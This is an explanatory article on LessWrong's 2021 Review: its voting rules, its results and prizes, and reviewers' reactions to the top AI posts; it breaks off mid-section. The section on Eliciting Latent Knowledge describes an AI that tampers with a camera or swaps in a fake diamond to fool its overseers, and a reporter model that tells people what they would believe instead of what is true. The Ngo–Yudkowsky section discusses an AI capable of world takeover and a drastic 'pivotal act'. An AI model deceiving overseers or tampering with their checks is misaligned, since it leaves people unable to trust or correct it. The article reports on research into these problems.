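# The LessWrong Review of posts from 2021: its results and how its leading AI posts have fared

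## How the LessWrong Review works and how the 2021 round was run

In the 2021 Review, a public assessment held in the winter of 2022–23, users of the internet forum LessWrong judged which of its 2021 posts had proved to be of lasting value. Two short essays on reasoning and conduct, Mark Xu's "Strong Evidence is Common" and Anna Salamon's "'PR' is corrosive; 'reputation' is not", took the first two places among 149 ranked posts. Four of the other eight posts in the top ten were about AI.

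### LessWrong and the purpose of the Review

LessWrong is a forum for essays and discussion about human reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about both subjects, started it in 2009. Activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak by 2015, according to a history on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. A full-time team relaunched LessWrong on new software in late 2017. In 2021 that team became Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs other projects.

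Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the running score is called karma. Users also earn karma from votes on what they write. Karma is a limited measure of quality because most votes come in the days after a post appears, before anyone can know whether its claims hold up or its advice works. In *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, which announced the following round, the team contrasted the Review with a daily life of "fads and chasing the sweet taste of karma and social approval". It wanted users to ask whether a post had helped them think better and had withstood further scrutiny.

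Waiting a year also changes what a commenter can usefully write. The EA Forum later borrowed the method, and *Effective Altruism The First Decade Forum Review* passed on LessWrong's advice that reviewers "distinguish between a post being an interesting hypothesis versus a robust argument".

The team had other aims besides better judgment of single posts. *Vote in the LessWrong review! (LW 2022 Review voting phase)* lists a longer-term cycle of feedback and reward for authors, and common knowledge of the site's best ideas. Raymond Arnold (Raemon), the Lightcone team member who ran much of the 2021 round, added another in *The 2021 Review Phase*. Arnold wanted the Review to show the team whether its work on the site was producing more intellectual progress, and thought it important that the answer could be "less overall progress this year". Some users had remarked that 2021 seemed to have fewer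 exciting posts than earlier years. Arnold partly shared the feeling but acknowledged that the Review had no real mechanism for comparing years. For the time being, users could check in the previous year's results how many posts they had rated highly.

### The three phases

Preliminary voting opened on December 1, 2022. Eligible users could browse all posts from 2021, or only those they had upvoted, and cast a provisional vote on any of them. The phase closed at midnight Pacific time at the start of December 15, which surprised at least one user who had planned to vote that day.

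A post needed two positive votes to advance, because the team thought at least two people should consider a post good before the forum spent time on it. One user wanted to vote against a prominent post and still see it reviewed, but the only solution offered was to vote for it temporarily and change the vote later. Members of the team argued the point again a year later, under the announcement of the 2022 round. Some held that a negative vote is good evidence that a post deserves a review, since somebody has gone out of their way to object to it. Others replied that many posts are bad and nobody can review them all. Under the 2021 rule, an influential post that had since lost its supporters could drop out before anyone explained what was wrong with it, so the final list probably leans toward posts that still had support.

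The second phase was for written reviews, and the team planned a month for it. A written review is a signed comment that assesses a post a year or more after publication. One review was enough to put a post on the final ballot, and no post could advance without one, however many preliminary votes it had. Authors could review their own work. Arnold asked above all for new information, such as a fact or a rebuttal of a key argument, and for concrete cases in which a post had helped someone. Arnold also paid for good reviews, and had paid $4,425 in total by the time *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* appeared.

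To get more posts reviewed, Arnold built a simplified page that asked each user for three reviews and listed the ten highest-ranked posts that still had none. The ranking used the preliminary votes of users with 1,000 or more karma, which gave these users some influence over which posts received attention, in addition to their extra weight in the final count. Arnold also recalculated the preliminary totals once during the phase so that reviewers could see which posts were likely to do well. Arnold thought that updating them continuously would have made people vote too strategically.

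In the third phase, users cast their final votes on a page that showed the reviews beside the posts. The review deadline was soft, so users could still add a neglected post to the ballot by reviewing it during the final vote. LessWrong dates the results of the 2020 round to February 2, 2022, and the results of the 2022 round to February 2, 2024. The 2021 results came out in early 2023, and Arnold announced the prizes after having the results for about a week.

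### How many took part

*Voting Results for the 2022 Review* sets the figures for 2021 beside those for the first round and for its own.

| | Posts from 2018 | Posts from 2021 | Posts from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts published | 1,703 | 4,506 | 5,330 |
| Nominated | 75 | 452 | 579 |
| Written reviews | 120 | 209 | 227 |
| Voters | 59 | 238 | 333 |
| Votes | 1,272 | 2,870 | 5,007 |

About one post in ten from 2021 received a nomination. According to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, 149 of the 452 nominated posts then received at least one review, or roughly one in thirty of all posts on the site that year. At the end of nominations, Arnold counted 139 participants, 1,815 votes and 72 reviews, so nearly two thirds of the eventual 209 reviews came later. Because the 209 reviews were spread over 149 posts, at least 89 posts must have reached the ballot with only one review.

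Other sources give different figures for two of these numbers. The announcement of the 2022 round put the output of 2021 at 4,250 posts, but it also gave 1,500 for 2018 where the results post has 1,703, so its counts were probably rounded or older. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023), a progress report that shares its main title with the announcement, gave 291 nominations for 2021 instead of 452. It also gave 339 for 2022, a year for which the results post lists 579 posts with any preliminary vote and 363 with two or more. Because 339 is close to 363, RobertM was almost certainly counting only posts that had passed the two-vote threshold. In that case, 291 posts from 2021 went forward to the review phase. About half of them received a review.

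### What a vote cost

Voters could vote for or against a post at one of three strengths. The labels for negative votes ranged from "misleading, harmful or unimportant" to "highly misleading, harmful or unimportant", so a negative vote did not distinguish a false claim from a trivial one. The team asked voters to judge how important a post was as an intellectual contribution, whether or not it would read well in a book. This mattered for long technical reports, which were too long for an anthology.

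| Strength | Meaning of a positive vote | Cost in points | Points per unit of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | quite important | 10 | 2.5 |
| 9 | a crucial piece of intellectual progress | 45 | 5 |

A vote of strength n uses n(n+1)/2 points. The first unit of strength takes one point, the second takes two more, and so on up to the ninth, which takes nine more. This is a variant of quadratic voting, in which the points needed for a vote rise roughly with the square of its strength, so strong votes use disproportionately many points. Each voter had a budget of 500 points. If a voter exceeded it, the software scaled down every vote on that person's ballot.

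A voter who gives a 9 to eleven posts uses 11 × 45 = 495 of the 500 points in the budget, and the votes have a total strength of 99. A twelfth 9 brings the points used to 540. If the software then shrinks every vote proportionally to fit the budget, each 9 counts as 9 × 500/540, or about 8.3, for a total of 100. The twelfth post gains about 8.3, nearly all of it taken from the other eleven. Any further 9s would split the same 100 among more posts.

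A voter with milder opinions can get much more total vote strength from the same budget. Someone who votes on all 149 posts, giving a 4 to 39 of them and a 1 to the remaining 110, uses 390 + 110 = 500 points. The total strength of those votes is 156 + 110 = 266, more than two and a half times that of the enthusiast for eleven posts, though the enthusiast still has more influence on each of those eleven.

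The 500-point budget can have constrained only a minority of voters. The 238 voters cast about twelve votes each on average, and a ballot of that length reaches 500 points only if nearly every vote is a 9. Unspent points had no other use, so someone with six or seven posts in mind gave up nothing by rating them all crucial. The budget put pressure on people with long ballots to vote more moderately.

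### Who could vote, and with what weight

Only users with accounts from before January 2021 could vote. Anyone could write a review, but the announcement did not make this obvious. One newer user nearly gave up on taking part before finding the rule in a comment thread.

The ranking used for the prizes came from a weighted score in which users with 1,000 or more karma had three times the voting weight of everyone else, as Arnold explained in *Prizes for the 2021 Review*. In the first round, on posts from 2018, only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote. Later rounds also admitted users with less karma. In the round on 2020 posts, voters as a whole strongly preferred microCOVID, a project for estimating the risk of catching Covid, while those with 1,000 or more karma put a draft report on AI timelines first. A user suggested setting a weight in advance, and Arnold mentioned a factor of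 three in reply.

It is hard to judge how much the factor mattered in 2021 without a breakdown of that year's voters by karma, but the 2022 round gives some idea. In 2022, 121 of the 333 voters (36 percent) had 1,000 or more karma, and they cast 2,801 of the 5,007 votes (56 percent). Tripling those votes raises their share to about 79 percent, ignoring differences in vote strength. If 2021 was at all similar, the weighted score largely reflected the opinion of the forum's established writers and commenters.

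The team dropped the triple weight in the round on 2023 posts. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* calls the old threshold an "arbitrary cliff" that gave people who had just reached 1,000 karma more power than Arnold intended and gave too little to those with a much longer record of good judgment. The new rule multiplies each review vote by the user's strong-vote power, the number of points that user can add to an ordinary post with an emphatic upvote. Each additional point of this power takes about twice as much karma as the one before. Users reach a multiplier of about six fairly quickly, most long-standing users have eight or nine, and a few have fourteen. The change removed the threshold but raised the ratio between the heaviest and lightest voters' weights from three to perhaps fourteen.

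### Writing from other sites

The only major change in the 2021 round was to admit work from outside LessWrong. Users could post a link to an essay or paper from 2021, and the moderators would backdate the link so that it qualified. The team decided on this at the last minute and reserved the right to reverse it. The team wanted to know how the best LessWrong posts compared with other things the site's readers had been reading, and which valuable ideas had never reached the forum. Reviewers would also give ideas from elsewhere that had influenced the community the same scrutiny as ideas that began on the site.

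Only a few outside pieces reached the final ballot. They included Lars Doucet's series on Georgism, the doctrine that governments should tax the value of land, and Scott Alexander's long essay on ivermectin as a treatment for Covid. Both had first appeared on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. So few entries allowed little comparison between LessWrong and the wider world, but the team offered to backdate outside work again for the 2022 round.

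### From printed books to a web page

After each of the first three rounds, Lightcone printed a set of books from the top posts. It planned at least one volume for 2021, perhaps with fewer posts, and the results post still included a promise of "Best of 2021 Books / Sequences". In December 2023 the team announced that it would not print books for 2021 or 2022, because a set took four to five months of staff time and lost money once that time was counted. In the comments on the announcement, one estimate of the yearly cost was $20,000 to $40,000, and another, which included the work the team would have to put off, was nearer $200,000. Much of the labor was checking, because even a small change to the margins meant looking through about a thousand pages again. In November 2026, the books page on LessWrong still offered printed volumes only for 2018, 2019 and 2020.

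A web page replaced the books. In *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages*, kave (2024) explained that only a small fraction of the essays' readers had ever seen the books, and that the team preferred to make the essays better to read on the site. The page, now called "Best of LessWrong", holds roughly the top fifty posts from every round, including 2021. It sorts them by subject into six collections, two of which cover AI strategy and technical AI safety, and readers can also list them by year in order of rank. Each winning post links to its written reviews above the title.

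## What the vote showed and what it can measure

The team published the results on February 1, 2023. The official list starts at 0, so every rank here is one higher than the official number.

| Rank | Post | Author | Subject | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong Evidence is Common | Mark Xu | Everyday life often supplies enough evidence for near-certainty, as when a stranger gives a name | $800 |
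| 2 | "PR" is corrosive; "reputation" is not | Anna Salamon | Guarding one's honor is a sounder guide than managing how everyone might react | $800 |
| 3 | Your Cheerful Price | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Ask people what payment would make them glad to do something, not merely willing | $600 |
| 4 | ARC's first technical report: Eliciting Latent Knowledge | Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Mark Xu | How to get an AI to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer | $600 |
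| 5 | This Can't Go On | Holden Karnofsky | Economic growth at today's rate cannot last another ten thousand years | $600 |
| 6 | Rationalism before the Sequences | Eric S. Raymond | Older sources of the ideas in the Sequences, Yudkowsky's founding essays for the site | $600 |
| 7 | Lies, Damn Lies, and Fabricated Options | Duncan Sabien | People reject real choices because they compare them with options that never existed | $600 |
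| 8 | Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute | Daniel Kokotajlo | What AI researchers could build with twelve orders of magnitude (a trillion times) more computing power | $600 |
| 9 | What 2026 looks like | Daniel Kokotajlo | A year-by-year story of AI progress from 2022 to 2026 | $600 |
| 10 | Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty | Richard Ngo, Eliezer Yudkowsky | A dialogue on how hard it will be to make advanced AI pursue what people intend | $600 |

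In *Prizes for the 2021 Review*, Arnold described the two winners as strong outliers, followed by a cluster of six or seven posts and then a smooth tail with no obvious cutoff. A difference of ten places therefore means little in most of the list. For example, the posts in 15th and 25th place may have had similar scores, and a few more ballots could have reversed their order.

Four of the ten are clearly about AI: the report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), both of Kokotajlo's posts, and the dialogue. "This Can't Go On" could also count, since it belongs to a series in which Karnofsky argues that AI could make this the most important century in history. Another five posts between 11th and 27th place are about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. They include Christiano's "Another (outer) alignment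 failure story" (18th) and John Wentworth's "The Plan" (22nd).

The dialogue in tenth place was the first in a series of conversations on AI risk that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's research organization, published from late 2021. The others did much worse. "Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss 'Takeoff Speeds'", about how abruptly AI will transform the world, came 49th. "Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains" came 100th and "Soares, Tallinn, and Yudkowsky discuss AGI cognition" 107th. "Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress" did not reach the ballot. The last conversation in the series appeared in 2022 and ranks 123rd in *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*.

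Posts in other series were just as scattered in the rankings. Karnofsky's series has posts in 5th and 17th place, but its introduction came 124th. Wentworth's two posts on testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, an idea about which concepts different minds will share, came 90th and 120th. Voters rated each post separately, which favors posts that readers can follow without having read others.

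### From scores to prizes

Arnold divided the winners into tiers mostly by looking for gaps in the weighted scores. The first two posts earned $800 each, the next eight $600 and the next seventeen $400. The tiers follow the ranking exactly down to 27th place.

Below that, Arnold named thirty honorable mentions, worth $100 to each author, and relied less on rank. Arnold mainly considered how many medium or strong votes a post had from users with 1,000 or more karma, but in some cases went by a personal sense of the post's importance. "Bets, Bonds, and Kindergarteners" came 54th and got nothing, while "Grokking the Intentional Stance" came 70th and got a mention. Arnold's own post on coordination, in 55th place, got a mention without money. The list omits "Worst-case thinking in AI alignment" (48th), probably by accident, since the payment totals include $100 for its author, Buck Shlegeris.

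Arnold openly overrode the vote in three cases. In one, the dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky would have earned $400 by score alone. Arnold moved it to the $600 tier because it had started "some of the most important conversations in the AI Alignment space", while conceding that it was hard to read and had no easily digestible lessons. In another, Arnold gave a mention to Vanessa Kosoy's "Infra-Bayesian physicalism", a mathematical theory of how an agent can reason about a world that contains it, even though it scored below the threshold and Arnold admitted to not really understanding the theory.

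In the third case, by contrast, a joke post called "Elephant seal 2" came 38th on the published list (Arnold gave its rank as 39), and Arnold used what the announcement called "dictatorial power" to refuse it a prize. A review of the joke had the second-most karma of any review, and Arnold refused to pay for that too. The team had asked voters to judge intellectual contribution, but enough of them voted for the joke to put it ahead of more than a hundred serious posts, including most of the MIRI conversations.

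The payments to authors total $16,300. Karnofsky declined $1,000 of this to avoid a possible conflict of interest. Arnold would have preferred much larger prizes, and thought there had been enough money for them before FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism. Arnold was unsure how much the prizes mattered to authors whose employers already paid them to write.

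Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, earned the most, although he had no post in the top ten. He won $2,800 for ten posts, six of them in the $400 tier. Kokotajlo came next with $1,600 for three posts. The five highest earners, who also included Sabien, Yudkowsky and Christiano, won $8,000 between them, almost half of the total.

### Rank and karma

If the Review had merely repeated the verdict of ordinary voting, it would have added little. Karma totals from 2025 allow a rough check. These five posts had almost the same karma:

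| Post | Karma | Rank in the Review |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's first technical report: Eliciting Latent Knowledge | 228 | 4 |
| Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute | 228 | 8 |
| Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years | 224 | 46 |
| What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean? | 222 | 61 |
| Gravity Turn | 220 | 111 |

About fifty other posts from 2021 had at least as much karma as the ELK report, and only three beat it in the Review.

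The pattern extends beyond these five posts, which belong to a group of fifty with between 162 and 228 karma. Thirty of the fifty reached the final ballot. Of these, the fifteen with the most karma had a median rank of 61st in the Review and the fifteen with the least had a median rank of 56th, so karma did not predict how well a post would do within this group. Karma and Review rank may agree better over the whole site, because the group covers a narrow range of karma and leaves out the fifty or so most popular posts of the year.

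The other twenty posts in the group never reached the ballot. A few were announcements or links, which nobody would expect in a review of lasting ideas. The others included "Speaking of Stag Hunts", which had 373 comments, and a post about the organization Leverage Research, which had 212. Heavy discussion within the community when a post appears earns karma quickly, but it did not get either of these posts onto the ballot a year later.

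Karma from 2025 is an imperfect measure of how popular posts were when the Review began, because the Review may have changed it. Winning posts have a permanent place on the "Best of LessWrong" page, and the site features them on its front page, where new readers find them and can vote them up. Some of the ELK report's 228 points may have come this way. If so, it had less karma when the Review began, and the gap between its popularity and its fourth place was wider than the table shows.

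### What a high score means

A post's total depends on how many voters remember it and how highly they rate it. Suppose 40 voters give a short essay a 4, and 15 voters give a long technical report a 9. Before any weighting by karma, the essay scores 160 and the report 135, even though everyone who rated the report thought it crucial. "Strong Evidence is Common" is a few hundred words long and needs no background. The ELK report is long and technical, so its fourth place probably reflects strong votes from fewer readers.

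The scale also didn't measure accuracy separately. A voter could call a post crucial because its claims were true, because it changed how people argued, or because it had been personally useful. "Your Cheerful Price" received the most reviews, and Arnold noted that many of the reviewers wanted to say it had helped them. That is good evidence that the advice works for some people. Helping readers is a different kind of success from forecasting correctly, and voters in early 2023 could hardly have judged the forecasts in a story that runs to 2026.

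The 238 voters were also self-selected. They had held accounts for about two years or more and cared enough about older posts to judge them. People who had left the forum because they disliked its direction were unlikely to return to vote, and researchers who had read the AI posts without joining could not vote. A high rank is therefore evidence of what committed members valued. Even these members showed little interest in criticism published as a separate post. A 2021 review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" came 144th, while the original came 8th.

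Some voters may also have voted tactically. Commenting on the results of the 2022 round, one user pointed out that voters have the most influence over the posts' order when they balance positive and negative votes, which means giving a -1 to many posts they have no objection to. On the 2021 ballot, someone could have given 75 posts a +1 and the other 74 a -1, using 149 of the 500 available points. Each favored post would have gained two points on each of the other 74. A +4 vote would have opened a wider gap but used ten points per post.

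The user thought the advantage was small and only vaguely remembered people saying they had done this. Still, it would explain why nearly every post in the 2022 results had a few negative votes.

A voter who gives -1 to every post except their favorites lowers all the other posts equally, so the order among those posts does not change. Such a ballot can change the order of a favorite and another post if their scores are close. The ranked posts of 2021 received about 19 votes each on average, if all the votes cast went to posts on the final list. Votes from users with 1,000 or more karma counted triple, so a -1 from one of them took three points off a post's score. A handful of such ballots could have moved posts several places near the bottom of the ranking, but could hardly have moved the top two.

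Another user, commenting on a later round, worried about the same tactic on a larger scale, since someone who reads the forum only for AI, or only for everything else, has a reason to vote down every post in the other category. The user proposed separate rankings, and added that much of the AI writing was so technical that they often felt unable to cast an informed vote on it. A team member replied that the team would probably separate the categories when presenting the top fifty, but was reluctant to change the results of the vote much.

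### Whether 2021 was a thin year

The voting also prompted complaints about the year's posts as a whole. One user read every 2021 post with more than 100 karma and was surprised not to be excited about the vast majority. Another, who owned and loved rereading the printed collections from the first two rounds, looked at the candidates and wondered "but where are the good ones?"

The second comparison was unfair to 2021 because the books held only the best posts of their years, as chosen by voters and editors, while the list of candidates held almost everything. The first user's reaction is harder to dismiss, because a filter of 100 karma had already removed most of the weak posts. But without a similar reading of the 2018 or 2019 posts, we can't tell whether those years would have looked any better.

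Arnold was not sure this impression was right, and suggested in *The 2021 Review Phase* that important progress had happened in the MIRI conversations in "a diffuse way", without producing many posts that gave readers a distinct concept.

The ranking is compatible with this explanation. If readers learned a little from each conversation, no single one would collect many votes of 9, and the series would be scattered through the ranking, as it was. The same would happen if readers had found the later conversations tedious or had stopped reading after the first, and the vote cannot separate these possibilities. The extra prize money for the first dialogue is not independent support either, because Arnold had formed this opinion of the conversations before the final vote and then used it to override the score.

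### Comparing one year with another

Comparing rounds would be the natural way to settle whether 2021 had fewer good posts than other years. The team had considered building software that would ask users to choose between two posts at a time, but judged that it would take too much engineering work. A team member suggested the easier method of dividing each post's score by the number of voters, then counting how many posts in each year pass a given threshold.

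This would be misleading because, on average, at least 29 percent of voters voted on each nominated post from 2018, while about 8 percent voted on each ranked post from 2021. The 59 voters in the round on 2018 posts cast about 22 votes each, compared with about 12 each in the round on 2021 posts, which had a longer list. So even if the posts from both years were equally good and rated equally generously, the average 2018 post would have more than three times the score per voter of the average 2021 post.

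Later rounds are closer in size, with 333 voters for 2022, 408 for 2023 and 363 for 2024. But *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* records that the team replaced the triple weight with a finer scale from the 2023 round on, so the later weighted scores are not directly comparable either.

The subjects of the leading posts are easier to compare than their scores. This count goes by titles and includes only posts plainly about AI:

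| Posts from | AI posts in the top 10 | AI posts in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4 | 6 |
| 2022 | 8 | 13 |
| 2023 | 4 | 10 |

AI posts kept most of their gains in the top twenty, although in the top ten they surged for one year and then returned to their old level. Ten posts are too few to be reliable evidence, and counting one or two borderline posts differently could change any of these numbers. Even a clear trend would show what voters cared about, not whether the posts had improved. The 2021 round came before AI posts dominated the top of the list, so those in its top ten had to compete with strong general essays.

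Every round since 2020 has opened between December 1 and December 5, according to LessWrong. The latest completed round, on posts from 2024, opened on December 1, 2025, and its results appeared on February 7, 2026. The round on 2025 posts would open in the first days of December 2026 on that schedule, but as of December 5 it is unclear whether it has opened.

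## What the written reviews said about the leading AI posts

Votes show how highly readers rated a post but not why. Reviews of three of the AI posts in the top ten give some of the reasons. The reviewers assumed that everyone had read the posts, so the posts need explaining first.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the ELK problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI operates the building's many devices, often in ways too complicated for a person to follow. The owner can see inside only through a camera.

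Part of the AI is a predictor that takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People judge whether such videos look good, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted videos this model rates highly. But the camera will also show a safe diamond if the actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

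To predict the footage correctly in such a case, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations, and this is the "latent knowledge" of the title. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second component, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The owner could then reject any plan for which the answer was no, even without understanding how the theft worked.

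The simplest way to train a reporter is to use cases that people can label with confidence, and hope that it will also answer correctly in harder ones. But this training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal variables into human concepts. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

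| Case | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the diamond is plainly safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Training: a thief plainly takes it | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Training: a thief takes it and the labeler misses this | Safe | Gone | Safe |
| Later use: tampering that no person could detect | No reliable label | Gone | Safe |

In the first two cases, both reporters match the labels, so training favors neither. In the third, the labeler's mistake makes training favor the simulator over the translator. Only the fourth case would expose the simulator, but people can't supply the correct label for it, so collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't solve the problem.

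Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing both sides of a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the method could still produce a bad reporter. One plausible counterexample, even an unlikely one, defeats a proposal.

In one round, the builder asks a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could discover, and the operator exploits one that an observer hasn't thought of. The observer will miss the attack, and a reporter that simulates this observer will get the label wrong. The breaker responds with a better simulator that checks for every flaw a human could think of. It matches the operator's labels, but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

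The builder then suggests using AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. The breaker replies that learning to predict something may take much less computing power than learning to explain it. A future system might predict how proteins fold using a fraction of the computing power needed by one that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. People and their assistants could then fall behind the predictor unless they used far more computing power than its developers did.

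Other proposals try to penalize the simulator more than the translator. The builder penalizes complexity because a simulator needs a complete model of human reasoning, whereas a translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's variables and human concepts. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If it does, then with a large enough predictor the translator becomes more complex than the simulator, and the penalty favors the simulator.

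A penalty on computing time was more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some clever set of training cases would give the translator a lasting advantage. They hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

### What the ELK reviewers wrote

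ARC's announcement of the report, which eventually placed fourth as a post, qualified for the ballot through its first review. The reviewer wrote it mainly because the post had no reviews and they thought it was too important to drop out. They called the report extremely thorough and a model of how to present concrete problems so that more people work on alignment, but they had stopped reading after the first few pages because it took so much effort.

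Akash, who had moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, recalled that ELK was one of the main topics of conversation there in January and February 2022. People held weekend retreats about it and discussed training strategies over meals, and many junior researchers used it to find out whether theoretical alignment work suited them. Akash also entered the competition that followed the report, in which ARC offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a proposed strategy. One round brought 30 proposals from 25 people, and ARC paid $70,000 in total to eight of them.

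Akash also persuaded a friend to come to Berkeley to work on ELK. The friend moved there and later became a research resident at the AI company Anthropic. Akash guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with the problem, and quite plausibly more than 500. The review describes influence that vote totals don't measure, though these numbers are only impressions and the friend might have entered the field anyway.

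The same review contains the most detailed criticism of the report. Akash thought the report was long and dense, and compared it to a paper without an introduction or a discussion section. Many people in Berkeley had been unsure whether ELK was the whole alignment problem, what work would remain once it was solved, and whether the reporter would have to be dangerously intelligent to interpret a superintelligent predictor. Christiano answered some of these questions later, in comments on other posts. Akash also sympathized with the worry that so much attention to one problem had reduced independent thinking about alignment.

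Akash mainly disagreed with ARC's focus on the worst case. To Akash, it seemed more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of disaster than to discard each one after a single counterexample. Christiano and colleagues had given two reasons for their approach. The first was that a method that depends on people outsmarting an AI may fail soon after AI reaches human level, when there might be little time to invent another. The second was that simplified worst cases let researchers test ideas on paper without waiting for experiments. Akash was not convinced, and wanted to know what ARC would do if it expected human-level AI within two years and still had no worst-case solution. This is a fair challenge, because the first reason assumes that a worst-case solution will be ready in time.

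Vaniver, another reviewer, was more positive, calling the report one of the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the AI safety community. Vaniver praised it for connecting toy demonstrations with philosophical problems and for getting many people to work on the same thing at once. Vaniver thought most readers did not realize how old the problem was, but gave Christiano, Cotra and Xu full credit for presenting it so well. ELK was still unsolved as far as Vaniver knew, but Vaniver saw one benefit of the shared effort as learning how fast progress in this area comes.

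One commenter disagreed about the report's value as an introduction and considered Christiano's "My research methodology", which explains the reasoning that led to ELK, substantially more useful. Voters ranked the report higher and put "My research methodology" 27th.

None of the three reviewers examined whether the breaker's counterexamples work. Vaniver had written about the technical questions elsewhere and deliberately left them out of the review, and Akash focused on the report's effects on people. The three reviews are good evidence that the report recruited and taught researchers, but they provide little evidence about whether the builder's proposals fail, as the report claims.

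### Ngo and Yudkowsky's disagreement

Ngo and Yudkowsky held their first conversation by text chat on September 5, 2021, with Nate Soares of MIRI as moderator. They discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Yudkowsky expected that, even if much else went well, AGI would be limited to a few groups for three months to two years. After that, he expected too many others to have systems that could destroy the world if someone ran them with more computing power.

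On this view, one of the first groups to build AGI must use it to stop everyone else from building a catastrophic one. Yudkowsky called this a pivotal act. The dialogue's example is building tiny self-replicating machines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Yudkowsky chose it only to show how powerful a pivotal act would have to be, and did not propose doing it.

The danger comes from the abilities an AI needs to carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky argued that very different achievements depend on the same ability to search through possible actions for those that lead to a desired result. A system that learns to drive red cars very well will also be nearly able to drive blue ones, whether or not its makers want this. Similarly, an AI that could invent the machines in the example would be nearly able to take over the world. He thought alignment techniques were on course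 to be far from adequate for using such a system safely.

Ngo accepted that aligning arbitrarily capable AI would be very difficult, but doubted that people would have to do it without help. An AI might come to understand the world much better than humans do while being much less "agentic", by which Ngo meant having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods. Such an AI could do alignment research before anyone built a more dangerous one.

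Ngo argued largely from how humans differ from trained networks. Evolution shaped people to survive in a harsh environment and compete for power, and hardly at all to do science. Training a network on mathematics or science would do little to give it the same drives. The language model GPT-3 could already do some reasoning with little sign of agency. Ngo also suggested that an AI trained on tasks lasting a few hours or days might lose track of its aims if it ran for a month. Yudkowsky replied that one language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens, or pieces of text, could handle about 4,000.

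Yudkowsky conceded that an AI could plausibly be superhuman at formal proofs without being agentic. He wrote that if proving a theorem could save the world, building such an AI would immediately become the best plan, but he knew of no pivotal act that consisted only of proofs. Scientific work requires hypotheses about the real world and planned experiments, and alignment research might also require detailed models of human psychology.

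Much of the disagreement depends on whether any pivotal act, meaning a task decisive enough to prevent catastrophe, is also narrow enough to be safe. Ngo thought alignment research might qualify as both, and that the ability to plan effects in the world comes in degrees, so an AI could have only a little of it. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than the underlying machinery, just as making one mRNA vaccine in the 16th century would have been nearly as hard as making a hundred million. Neither proved his case. Yudkowsky relied on a theory of intelligence that had been hard to convey, and Ngo left the details of a safe pivotal act vague and promised to think more about them.

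Later that month, Ngo set out a more positive case in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He began by observing that AI had already met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with systems far less general than people had thought necessary.

### How readers received the dialogue

Some of the difficulty that Arnold mentioned in *Prizes for the 2021 Review* comes from the post's format, a lightly edited chat log with summaries and comments added. Yudkowsky admitted in a preface that some replies might look evasive. He had arrived with guesses about where Ngo would disagree, and often addressed those before answering Ngo's questions. He also said several times that the central idea might be impossible to teach without something like homework exercises, which nobody had yet devised.

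Two pieces from January 2022 give some independent support to Arnold's claim that the dialogue started important conversations. Rohin Shah summarized Yudkowsky's argument step by step among the highlights of the Alignment Newsletter (2022), and Scott Alexander published an essay on Astral Codex Ten (2022) about the debate. Both introduced the debate to readers who had not read the full transcript.

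The dialogue's reviewer thought it might be the best of the MIRI conversations. They found Yudkowsky's arguments important and even obvious, but "kind of closed off", because someone who accepts them has little idea what to do next. The reviewer believed that many people in AI safety say they find the arguments compelling but have jobs and funding that depend on the arguments being false. They called their previous two years of supporting this community one of the biggest mistakes of their life, and thought more engagement with the dialogues might have prevented it.

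Another user objected that the post had not existed two years earlier. The reviewer answered that they had helped edit an early version, but accepted that some of their plans had come before it. The reviewer also asked for a new dialogue between Yudkowsky and either Soares or Wentworth, who agree with him on more and could discuss with him what to do next.

This review shows how seriously at least one reader took the argument, and why someone might value the post without being able to apply it. It is weak evidence that Yudkowsky was right, because the reviewer already agreed with him and did not go through Ngo's objections.

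### A trillion times more computing power

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Kokotajlo imagines that a fairy visits Earth in 2016 and makes computers a trillion (10¹²) times faster, with memory and other hardware to match. He asks what researchers could have built by the end of 2020 with the ideas they really had in those years. GPT-3 and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, each took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Similar projects in the story could use 10³⁵.

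Kokotajlo sketches five projects:

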